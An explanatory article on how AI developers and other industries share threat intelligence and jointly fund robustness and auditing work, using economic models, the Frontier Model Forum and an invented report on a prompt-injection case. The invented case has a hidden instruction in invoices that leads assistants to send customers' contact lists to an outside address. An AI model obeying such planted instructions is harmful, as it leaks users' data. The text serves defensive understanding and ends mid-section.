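# How AI companies and other industries share threat intelligence and pool investment in the robustness and auditing of large language models

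## What is shared, what is pooled, and who takes part

Organisations that build or use large language models exchange information about attacks, and some also pay jointly for research and testing that no single company would fund. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is an AI model trained on text that produces text, code or actions in response to instructions. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, are commercial rivals, but they often face the same attackers. A trick that gets past one company's safeguards may work on another's, and a person who loses an account with one developer can open an account with another.

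Much of the information that AI companies and other industries share is threat intelligence, which describes attackers, their methods and the traces they leave in a form defenders can act on. Their joint spending goes largely to robustness and auditing. Robustness is how well a model and its safeguards withstand attempts to make them fail. In an audit, people who did not build a model or company examine it against stated criteria.

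### How models are protected and attacked

A developer first trains an LLM to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. The developer then trains it on example answers and on ratings of its own answers to teach it to follow instructions and refuse requests the developer has ruled out. The result is a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them secret and let customers use the model only over the internet, through an account.

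Refusals learned in training are unreliable on their own, because nobody can foresee every way of phrasing a harmful request. Developers therefore add filters, often smaller models, that check users' messages and the model's replies. They also use software and staff to look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and suspend the accounts behind them. In 2025, Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state. According to Insurance Business' *Anthropic AI used in state backed hacking*, the group had used Anthropic's Claude Code to find vulnerabilities and harvest credentials, and the campaign ran largely without human direction. Filters and monitoring work only while the developer hosts the model, because someone running a downloaded model on a private machine can leave out the filters and has no account for the developer to monitor or suspend.

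A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give answers its safeguards should prevent, and the attacker is the user who types it. In prompt injection, the user is more often the victim. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or other material that the model reads while working for the user, and the model may follow them. The damage can be much greater when the model has access to the user's mailbox, files or code.

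Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants material in the texts a model learns from, so the flaw is present before any customer uses the model. Theft of the weights gives the thief the entire model, without the filters and monitoring around it. Adversarial distillation is a slower and less complete way of copying, in which a company collects the outputs of another company's model in bulk, against that company's terms, and trains its own model on them. *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors*, an anonymous article in The AI Report, says the copy could reach 80% to 90% of the original's performance with considerably less computing power, though this figure is best treated as a rough guess. Google's threat intelligence staff have warned of a rise in such attempts against Gemini.

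These are all attacks on a model. Criminals and spies also use LLMs to break into other systems, which may contain no AI at all. The two kinds of attack overlap, since an intruder may have to jailbreak a well-guarded model to use it this way. But a developer can repair a weakness in its own model, whereas a hospital or ministry attacked with somebody else's model has to repair its own network, usually without knowing which model the intruder used.

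### Sharing, reporting and response

People in the field often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the industry-funded non-profit of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes the terms most clearly. The table follows the definitions in its issue brief of 12 May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*.

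| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing, usually ahead of any particular event | After an event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Many directions | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Basis | Voluntary and dependent on trust | Usually a law, regulation or order | The affected developer's own plans, plus any duty to involve others |
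| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment, repair and recovery |
| Main participants | Developers, researchers, governments, civil society | The reporting company and a regulator | The developer's technical, legal and security teams, with outside help |

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps British organisations defend their networks, illustrates how reporting, response and threat intelligence fit together. It deals with cyberattacks of every kind, with or without AI. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to 31 August 2026. Fewer than one in five of these (337) required its support, and 80 of those 337 were nationally significant. The agency also shares threat intelligence through its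 Early Warning service, which alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected compromises, several times the number that reported an attack.

The boundary matters most for near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. A near miss may fall below the legal threshold for a report and still be what another developer needs to know. The Frontier Model Forum favors sharing such cases through voluntary channels. It warns governments against making companies file a report whenever they contribute to a sharing forum, because companies would then share less. In its view, broad definitions of an incident would make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones, and deadlines that require a finished analysis would lead to unreliable reports. It adds that a duty to report does not provide the staff or plans needed to respond.

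The Forum's members are among the companies that reporting laws would bind, so they stand to benefit from the narrow definitions and longer deadlines it prefers. A regulator might reasonably accept many trivial reports to miss fewer serious ones. The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to its slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency (*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026).

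### Sharing information and pooling resources

A company that shares the description of a jailbreak still has the description. In pooling, participants commit money, computing power, tools or staff to a common effort, and a dollar or an hour of computing that goes to one project is not available for another. Someone has to decide how much each participant contributes and which projects come first. Sharing raises few such questions, and its difficulties have more to do with confidentiality and whether the others will give anything in return.

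The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) both shares information and pools money. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists more than $10 million for research, allocated through a partnership with the AI Safety Fund, alongside the members' agreement to share information. The money helped pay for new safety evaluations, including a test of what models can do in virology. Shared information can also become a common tool. The FMF's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members exchanged collections of jailbreaks and that the FMF used the agreement to develop datasets for evaluating models. The datasets concern "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, meaning requests that could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm.

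Specialists outside the Forum also treat information sharing and joint investment as separate needs. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked the work that would most improve AI security. They put information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems came first in importance, and an open library of security tools and guidance came first in cost-effectiveness. Partnerships for joint investment between governments and private developers came sixth in importance, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems came seventh. One argument for public money is that some protective measures would benefit a whole country but cost more than any one company could justify commercially.

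The rankings reflect the judgement of a small group. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells audits and red teaming (testing a system by attacking it with permission). They disclose that the recommendations could expand its market. RAND, a research institute that employs other members of the group, had independent reviewers look specifically for signs that this commercial interest had influenced the work.

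### Who takes part

Frontier developers can see how people use the models they host, including the prompts and the accounts behind them. Companies that deploy those models, for example in customer service or software development, see how the models handle real documents and customers, which is where prompt injection is likely to surface. Security firms investigate intrusions in their clients' networks and find the tools that attackers leave behind. Governments hold classified intelligence about hostile states, and Gekker and colleagues list sharing it with developers among the coordination mechanisms still to be built. Auditors and academic researchers find flaws by testing models, sometimes without the developer's cooperation.

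Some organisations belong to more than one of these groups. Microsoft develops models, builds them into its own products, sells security services and publishes research on hostile states' hackers. An airline that uses a chatbot has a much narrower view, and may learn of a weakness in the underlying model only if the developer warns it.

### From industry exchanges to the attacks of autumn 2026

Older industries gave AI companies the idea of a standing exchange between competitors. In May 1998 President Bill Clinton ordered US agencies to work with the private owners of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, and encouraged those industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). Member firms report threats they have seen to their industry's ISAC, analysts compare the reports, and the other members receive a warning that need not name the firm that reported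 the threat. The financial industry opened its centre in 1999, and many other industries followed. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC for AI.

Fear of lawsuits still kept some firms from sharing cyber threat information. Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which protects firms that share it. Congress passed the law years before LLMs became consumer products.

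Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, announcing it a week after President Joe Biden met seven AI companies to seek voluntary safeguards (AIwire, *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic Form Coalition for Responsible AI*, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined later. The founders gave the Forum a mandate to build secure channels among companies, governments and others, but its members did not sign a sharing agreement until March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it spent a year working with members' experts and lawyers to settle the agreement's scope and legal protections. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and at that stage only members could take part. By May 2026 the Forum was still working to bring in other frontier developers and exploring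 what it could share with governments.

Meanwhile, attackers were becoming more skilled at using models, though their early efforts were often clumsy. In July 2026, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) described a ransomware attack in which an AI agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds but may have invented a bitcoin address used in the attack. The same month, a developer published ARTEX, an open-source program that directs AI agents through a simulated break-in so that organisations can find their own weaknesses, but criminals and state-backed groups soon used it against real targets.

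On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported a "marked" increase in AI-assisted attacks across sectors (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). It dated the rise to September. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the agency blamed freely available attack frameworks, which intruders combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The frameworks work faster than human intruders, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, but they are noisy and so, for now, easy to detect. The NCSC found no new kind of weakness in these attacks and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This is consistent with its 2025 forecast, reported in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, that AI would increase the volume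 and impact of intrusions through 2027 by improving existing methods.

The scale of the rise is harder to determine because each organisation counted something different. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reported that the security firm Infrawatch found software of this kind on 8,105 machines. The frameworks began as legitimate testing tools, so the number of installations does not directly indicate the number of attacks. Infrawatch also saw intrusions surge in October and the number of ARTEX servers climb sharply in early November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. Microsoft identified six Chinese and North Korean groups that used ARTEX. The European Commission confirmed that an AI-driven attack had taken some of its systems offline.

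On 1 December, Peter Haigh wrote in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Frontier developers can trace and close accounts that feed illegal resellers and warn one another about the customers behind those accounts, but they cannot see an attacker who runs an open model on private hardware. In those cases, the evidence is held by the victims, the security firms they hire and the agencies they call.

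## Why competing companies share, and why they hold back

A company that describes an attack to its competitors spends staff time, admits a weakness, and may lose control of what it disclosed. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) recounts how, in January 2003, the security firm Next Generation Software Services accused CERT, a US-funded reporting centre, of passing the firm's findings to third parties, including potential competitors. The firm eventually cut its ties with CERT. Most of the benefit of a report goes to whoever receives it, so each company would like to leave the reporting to others and benefit without contributing, which economists call free riding.

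### The sharing game

Suppose that five firms each discover a new attack every month. Writing up an attack takes a firm 3 units of work and saves each of the other four firms 2 units. If all five share, each saves 8 units from the others' reports and spends 3 on its own, for a net gain of 5. A firm that keeps quiet while the others share gains 8. If nobody else shares, a firm gains 0 by keeping quiet and loses 3 by sharing. Keeping quiet is therefore better by 3 whatever the others do, but if all five firms reason this way, each gains 0 instead of 5.

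The calculation changes if the same firms meet every month and permanently cut off anyone who withholds. Let the discount factor d be the value a firm places today on receiving 1 next month. It is close to 1 for a patient firm and close to 0 for one that cares only about the present. A firm that always shares receives 5 + 5d + 5d² + …, which equals 5/(1−d). A firm that withholds gets 8 once and nothing afterwards. A firm therefore does at least as well by sharing when 5/(1−d) ≥ 8, or d ≥ 3/8. Almost any firm that plans to stay in business has a discount factor above that.

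The threat of exclusion also has weaknesses. Once the group has expelled a member, the remaining four each gain only 3 a month by sharing, against 6 for keeping quiet, so they need a discount factor of at least 1/2 to keep sharing. Each would also gain 2 a month by readmitting the expelled firm if it now shared, and the threat deters a firm less if it expects to be readmitted.

The other companies must also notice the withholding, which is difficult because a company that reports no attacks may have found none. If a company that withholds has only a one-in-five chance of being caught each month, the minimum discount factor doubles, from 3/8 to 3/4.

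Sharing is harder to sustain when firms are unequal. A developer with far more users than the other four may already know most of what they report. If each of their reports saves it only 0.5, it gains 2 a month and loses 3 by sharing, so sharing isn't worthwhile however much it values future benefits.

Sharing can also collapse if the firms know when the relationship will end. In the last month, no firm has anything to lose by withholding, so none shares. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Sharing is less likely to collapse if the end date is uncertain. For a firm with a discount factor of 0.9, sharing is still worthwhile as long as the exchange has at least a 42% chance of continuing each month.

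All this favours small groups of similar companies that expect to deal with one another for years. The Frontier Model Forum, which has six members, fits this description fairly well.

### When firms also choose how much to spend

Unlike the sharing game, two early economic models let firms choose how much to spend on security as well as how much to share. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) model two firms that each want to minimise their security spending plus their expected loss from a breach. They assume that one firm's breach neither helps nor harms the other's sales, so the model leaves out competition.

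In the simplest version of the model, security work shared by a partner protects a firm as well as its own work does. Suppose each firm would spend 10 alone, and an agreement obliges each to share half its work. Each then spends 6.67 and receives the equivalent of 3.33 from its partner, so both are as secure as before for a third less money. In the general version, enforced sharing always lowers a firm's total expected cost, but it can leave the firm less secure. In one example, a firm with 100 to lose cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The money saved is greater than the increase in expected loss.

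If the firms can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is for neither to share anything, even though sharing costs nothing in the model. The more a firm shares, the less its partner needs to spend on security, which leaves the partner with less to offer in return. In the example above, if one firm stops sharing, its partner has to spend the full 10. The firm that stopped then receives the equivalent of 5 and needs to spend only 5 itself, instead of 6.67. Its partner has the same incentive to stop, and once both do, each spends 10 again.

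Gordon and colleagues propose that the sharing body charge each firm for its partner's actual losses and give each a fixed subsidy in return. Each firm would then have a financial reason to prevent breaches at both. However, the sharing body would need to verify every loss and know how security spending affects each firm's risk. AI companies would probably find this disclosure harder to accept than the sharing itself.

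Gal-Or and Ghose model two competing firms that sell similar products and choose their security spending and sharing before they set prices. A firm risks losing customers if the information it shares leaks. But its sharing also makes customers more confident in the other firm's product, which increases demand for that product and lets the rival raise its price. The first firm is then under less pressure to keep its own price low.

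Under these assumptions, a firm that shares or invests more encourages its rival to do the same. Larger firms share more because they earn the benefit on more sales. Firms with closely competing products also share more, because they gain the most when price competition eases. Firms still share less than would maximise their joint profits, and even that level of sharing is lower than would be best for society. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore favour coordination on security, provided that firms do not use it to fix prices.

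The models give different results on free riding because their firms react differently to a partner's help. In the model of Gordon and colleagues, a firm that receives help invests less in its own security, whereas in Gal-Or and Ghose's it has more business to protect and invests more. Gordon and colleagues leave competition out of their model but remark that a firm that profits from a rival's breach has a further reason to withhold information. Gal-Or and Ghose find that closer competition increases sharing only if sharing helps the rival's sales, and that neither firm shares if it hurts them.

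An LLM developer's incentive to share depends heavily on what customers do after a rival's failure. A bank that reads about a chatbot leaking a client's records might give up on chatbots altogether, which gives every developer a stake in preventing the next leak. If the bank switches to another developer instead, that developer gains from its rival's trouble. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, the incentive to share also weakens when security costs rise with sales, because shared information then lowers the rival's cost per sale and allows it to cut prices. Filters that check every message have costs that rise with sales.

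Adversarial distillation may not fit the other model, in which Gordon and colleagues assume that a partner's information never makes a firm's own security work more valuable. They call the opposite case unrealistic. But Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, testified that the information needed to counter distillation is spread across many companies, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. One developer's list of suspicious accounts may mean little until a second developer finds the same pattern, which gives both more reason to investigate. If so, the incentive in the model reverses, and a firm that shares information leads its partner to do more security work. Still, Forum members had not discussed how to counter distillation, which Meserole attributed to antitrust concerns.

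Both papers end by calling for rigorous empirical studies. The evidence available to Gordon and colleagues included a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. The survey does little to test either model, because free riding would explain these answers, but so would embarrassment or never having heard of an ISAC.

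### Paying for research together

Another worry is that companies that plan their research together might agree to do less of it. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988) worked out when this happens. In their model, two firms make the same product and first choose how much research to do, then how much to produce. Research lowers a firm's production cost, and its rival gets a share b of that saving for free. This share, between 0 and 1, is called the spillover. Each additional unit of research costs more than the last.

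Suppose that market size minus initial production cost is 10, the slope of demand is 1 and the research cost parameter is 2. If the two firms choose their research separately, each does 10(2−b)/(9−(2−b)(1+b)) units. If they choose it jointly to maximise their combined profit, but still compete for customers, each does 10(1+b)/(9−(1+b)²).

| Spillover b | Research per firm, alone | Research per firm, cooperating | Profit per firm, alone | Profit per firm, cooperating |
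|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.63 | 1.59 | 12.3 | 13.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 | 16.2 | 17.4 |

The turning point is b = 1/2 because a firm's research affects its rival in two opposite ways. The spillover lowers the rival's costs, but the research lowers the firm's own costs by more, so the firm produces more and drives down the price at which both sell. The net effect on the rival's output is (2b−1)/3 for each unit of research, which is positive only when b exceeds 1/2. Cooperating firms take this effect into account and firms acting alone don't, so cooperating firms do more research than they would alone when b is above 1/2 and less when it is below.

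Cooperation raises the firms' profits whether spillovers are high or low, so their support for a joint programme doesn't show that the public will benefit. When spillovers are high (b = 0.8), cooperation raises total output from 8.8 to 10.4. When they are low (b = 0.2), it reduces output from 8.8 to 7.9, and the firms profit by agreeing to spend less on research.

Some kinds of safety research probably leak to rivals much more than others. In a 1990 erratum, *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin add that generic, early-stage research tends to spill over more than applied development. A general method for making models resist jailbreaks would be generic research, while fine-tuning a filter for one company's product is closer to applied development. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly distinguishes small improvements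 to established techniques, which make up much of AI safety research, from exploratory work. Exploratory work has large spillovers and high upfront costs, so companies probably do too little of it.

The model fits safety research less well in assuming that firms can buy any amount of research, however small. A large test programme may be worthless at half the size, and pooling can make such a programme possible even when spillovers are low. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) adds that shared computing power could help smaller developers test their models, and that exchanging methods saves companies from repeating one another's work.

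A bigger difference is that research in the model pays for itself through lower costs and higher sales, while safety research may delay a profitable product or prevent harm to people who buy from neither firm. Two companies planning together would still neglect those people, so even successful cooperation can produce too little safety research.

Compulsory insurance is one way to make companies contribute to shared research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that if AI companies had to insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, they would in effect be members of a joint safety research venture. But an insurer has little reason to fund speculative techniques with no bearing on products its policyholders already sell.

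### Safety as a collective action problem

Companies' incentives to share information depend partly on how much safety work they do. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that competition can lead companies to do less of this work than they themselves would prefer.

They argue that a company gains by releasing its product first. Testing takes time and money, so a company that cuts its testing can release sooner and improve its expected place in the race. Its rivals fall back and have a reason to cut theirs too. Once every company has done so, they hold roughly the same positions as before but have riskier products. This is a collective action problem, in which all would do better by cooperating but each expects to gain by defecting. Cooperating here means keeping up an acceptable level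 of safety work, and the companies can still compete in everything else.

According to Askell and colleagues, companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust others to reciprocate and expect large gains if everyone cooperates. It also helps if a company loses little by being the only careful one, gains little by undercutting a careful rival, and suffers badly when nobody is careful.

Suppose, for example, that a company earns 5 if both it and its rival are careful, 4 if it undercuts a careful rival, 2 if both are careless and 0 if it alone is careful. The company does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. If stricter liability law cuts the reward for undercutting from 4 to 3, that threshold falls to one half. If undercutting earned 6, the company would do better in a single round by being careless, however much it trusted its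 rival. Sharing safety incidents could help build trust, since a company that reports its own near misses gives rivals some evidence of how it behaves.

Competition can also give companies a reason to invest in safety. If customers can tell which products are safer, they will pay more for them, and a company with a bad record loses business or faces lawsuits. Askell and colleagues accept this as the standard view of product safety and suggest that it explains why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and lost customers make safety failures expensive for them.

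They doubt that the same forces are strong enough in AI. Customers cannot easily inspect a complex model, and developers may misjudge the risk. Some of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. If progress is very fast, one company might pull so far ahead that customers and courts could not discipline it in time. Development would then resemble a single round more than a repeated game, which weakens cooperation for the same reason that a known final month does. But they also point out that later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Where this outweighs the advantage of arriving first, companies are under less pressure to cut corners.

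A company that wins customers by being safer has good reason to invest in safety, but just as much reason to keep its best methods secret. It might still warn rivals about a particular attacker, because that gives away much less of its advantage than explaining how its defences work.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a developer that supplies an LLM to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer chatbots. Accidents like bad legal advice cost the agencies money, and both they and the developer can pay for further safety training. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take sales from the others. The developer may invest too little because it cannot collect in fees the full value of its training to the agencies.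 This suggests that businesses using the same model could benefit from paying jointly for its developer's safety work. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, where customers' losses would be a poor guide to the total harm.

Whether the danger of unsafe development slows a race depends on who bears the risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which a company moves 1.5 steps forward each round if it develops unsafely and 1 step if it develops safely. Two unsafe companies earn 2 each per round, and two safe ones earn 1 each. Unsafe development carries a growing risk for the company that chose it, so each company is mostly risking its own future.

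*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading firm's capabilities run ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is intermediate, racing and holding back are both equilibria, and which one occurs can depend on the firms' expectations. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and even purely self-interested firms have reason to hold back.

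Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, just as sharing is in the sharing game when withholding goes undetected. Suppose safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development and a firm can hide its progress for six months. If it secretly races while its rival develops only as fast as safety research advances, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an independent evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, inside the company could shorten the time it can hide its progress.

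*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that an industry with the same total resources devotes more of them to speed when they are divided among more competitors.

Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety research as given, so the firms in their model cannot raise it by pooling money or exchanging findings. But they find that faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. If joint research speeds up safety work, it could therefore help companies sustain restraint as well as make their AI systems safer. It would not guarantee restraint, because racing can remain an equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model even when safety research advances almost as fast as development can.

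## What a shared report about an attack on a language model contains, and how it is used

A report about an attack makes its recipient safer only if the recipient's own model has the same weakness and the recipient can turn the report into a working defence. Economic models of sharing instead treat information as a quantity that makes any recipient safer. The following invented case shows how much work the recipient has to do.

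### From detection to defence

Suppose a developer, Alder, hosts an assistant that reads business documents and can send email. On 10 November, its monitoring software detects that 14 customers' assistants have tried to send messages to the same unfamiliar network address. An analyst finds that each assistant had just summarised an invoice containing a hidden instruction to send the customer's contact list there. Alder blocks the address and starts a report.

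The analyst removes the invoices, contact lists and customers' conversations, because another developer doesn't need them. Deleting only names and account numbers would not be enough, since an unusual order can identify a customer by itself. The report still describes where the attacker hid the instruction, what it was disguised as and what it made the assistant do. The analyst also writes 50 reworded versions of the instruction and builds a small detector. The detector catches 45 of the 50 versions and wrongly flags 10 of 10,000 ordinary conversations.

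Alder writes the report in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) so that other companies' software can read it. *STIX v2.1*, from the industry standards body OASIS, defines STIX as a language for describing cyber threats and what defenders observe of them. A STIX file holds separate objects, such as an attacker, a technique and an indicator (an observable trace of the attack), and the links between them. A simplified version of Alder's record might look like this.

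| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Hidden instruction in supplier invoices |
| Valid | 10 November to 10 December 2026 |
| Indicator | Outgoing messages to 192.0.2.44 (an address reserved for examples) |
| Behaviour | While summarising a document, the assistant sends contact details to an outside address |
| ATLAS technique | Indirect prompt injection |
| Test on Alder's model | 9 successes in 20 runs, with model version and settings |
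| Detector | Catches 90% of reworded versions, wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary conversations |
| Confidence | 70 out of 100 |
| Handling | TLP:AMBER |
| Attack text | Withheld, available to named staff on request |

STIX has standard fields for the name, dates, network address, confidence and handling label, but it handles prompts less well. The security blog dogesec describes where the existing objects are inadequate for natural language and offers a trial version with a custom object for prompts. A custom object helps only recipients whose software recognises it.

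The ATLAS entry refers to a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit. The catalogue lets analysts who would describe the same attack differently file it under the same technique. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), it contained 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025, when MITRE also began grading techniques by the evidence for them. "Feasible", for example, means a technique has worked in a research setting. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project in which companies such as JPMorganChase, HCA Healthcare and Siemens helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly.

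MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, covers intrusions into computer systems generally, and suits cases where the model is the attacker's tool. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic used it to classify a year of real attacks. The boundary between the two catalogues is becoming less clear, because the October 2026 version of ATT&CK added AI-focused techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

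Alder must also decide who may see the report. It uses the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of four labels that FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, defines in *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), explains what each label allows. RED limits information to the participants in the exchange, AMBER to their organisations and clients, and GREEN to the wider community, while CLEAR sets no limit. A stricter form of AMBER excludes clients. Sharing the information beyond these limits requires the source's explicit permission.

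The labels work only if recipients honour them. They restrict who may see a report but not how recipients may use it. An engineer who adds an AMBER prompt to a public model's training data has shown it to nobody outside the company, yet the model might later reproduce it. Members of an exchange therefore have to agree separately on permitted uses.

Alder then places the record on a server that uses TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information), a protocol for sending STIX files over an encrypted web connection. The server sorts records into collections. A member's software logs in, requests new records and receives only those in collections the member may read.

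A second developer, Birch, downloads the record, requests the attack text and tries it on its own model in an isolated environment. Birch would learn little from one attempt, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same attack may work once and then fail. If the attack succeeds in 5% of runs, ten runs will all fail about 60% of the time. At that rate, Birch needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

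If the attack works, Birch can add the detector to its filters, at first only logging what it flags. Retraining the model takes longer. Birch might train on 40 of the reworded versions and hold back the other 10 to check that the model has learned to ignore such instructions and hasn't just memorised the wording. The training set also needs harmless invoices, or the model may start refusing to read any invoice. Public collections often lack harmless examples or label them badly. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites an assessment by the security firm HiddenLayer that advised against using several prompt-injection datasets, including one with 602,000 unlabelled samples.

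### What to share when the wording can change

A conventional report can often name a malicious file or a flawed version of a program, and the remedy is a patch. But when a model finds and uses access it should not have had, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish", as Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says in Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026). Filters and retraining make an attack less likely to work, but they seldom remove the underlying weakness. The attack text is also dangerous in itself, because anyone who obtains a working jailbreak can type it in.

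A sender can share several things in place of the full text, or alongside it.

| What the sender shares | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Identical files or prompts | Changing one character defeats it |
| Similarity fingerprint | Altered files and close paraphrases | It also matches harmless text on the same subject |
| Classifier | New wordings of a known kind of attack | An attacker who gets a copy can practise against it |
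| Description of behaviour | The method or its result, however worded | Each recipient has to build a detector from it |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file or text, and any change to the original produces a completely different one. Hashes therefore work well for identifying files that attackers copy unaltered. Krawczyk and colleagues list hashes of malicious model files from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, and a company can check its downloads against such a list almost instantly. They also suggest using fuzzy hashes, a technique from malware analysis that gives similar files similar fingerprints and so can catch a slightly modified copy.

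Exact hashes are much less useful for prompts. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used hashes to remove exact duplicates from a public competition's results, which left 8,648 successful attacks. They then compared the attacks by meaning, using software that converts similar texts into similar lists of numbers. They found a group of 63 attacks, all written by one participant, that differed only slightly from one another and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, against nine models. Exact hashes would not have shown that these attacks were related.

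Comparing meanings also has drawbacks. The sender and recipient need the same software to convert text into numbers, and the recipient may be able to reconstruct part of the text from those numbers. A student's question about how an attack works may also come close to matching the attack.

dogesec recommends rules written in a format called NOVA, which uses comparisons of meaning and an LLM's judgement so that a rule still matches after an attacker rewrites the prompt. Such a rule is easier to read and correct than a classifier. But running an LLM on every message costs money, and a hostile message may manipulate the LLM that checks it.

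For attacks on assistants that can take actions, a report is often more useful when it describes the attack's result. However the attacker rewords the invoice, the attack still requires the assistant to send the contact list somewhere, and Birch can watch for that without seeing the prompt. This works less well for a jailbreak whose only result is text.

### Comparing lists without revealing them

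Alder and Birch may want to know whether they have suspended the same customers without sharing their full lists. Exchanging hashed email addresses gives little protection, because Birch could hash every address it knows and look for matches. Private set intersection is a family of cryptographic methods that let two parties find the entries they have in common while learning little else about each other's lists beyond their approximate length.

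One version relies on the fact that raising a number to two powers gives the same result in either order. The companies turn each entry into a number by an agreed method, and each company chooses a secret power. In a toy example, they divide each result by 23 and keep only the remainder. Suppose a customer on both lists becomes 4, Alder's secret power is 3 and Birch's is 5.

- Alder computes 4³ = 64, which leaves 18, and sends it to Birch. Birch raises 18 to the power 5, which leaves 3.
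- Birch computes 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12, and sends it to Alder. Alder raises 12 to the power 3, which also leaves 3.

The results match, so the customer is on both lists. A different customer whose number is 9 would end up as 6. In practice the numbers are so large that neither company can feasibly work out the other's secret power or the entries that are only on the other's list.

The basic method finds only exact matches, so it works for account details, payment cards and file hashes but not for reworded prompts, which produce unrelated numbers. A dishonest participant can also add guesses to its list to find out who is on the other company's list. A match shows only that both companies suspended the customer, and both may have done so by mistake.

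### Why most alarms are false

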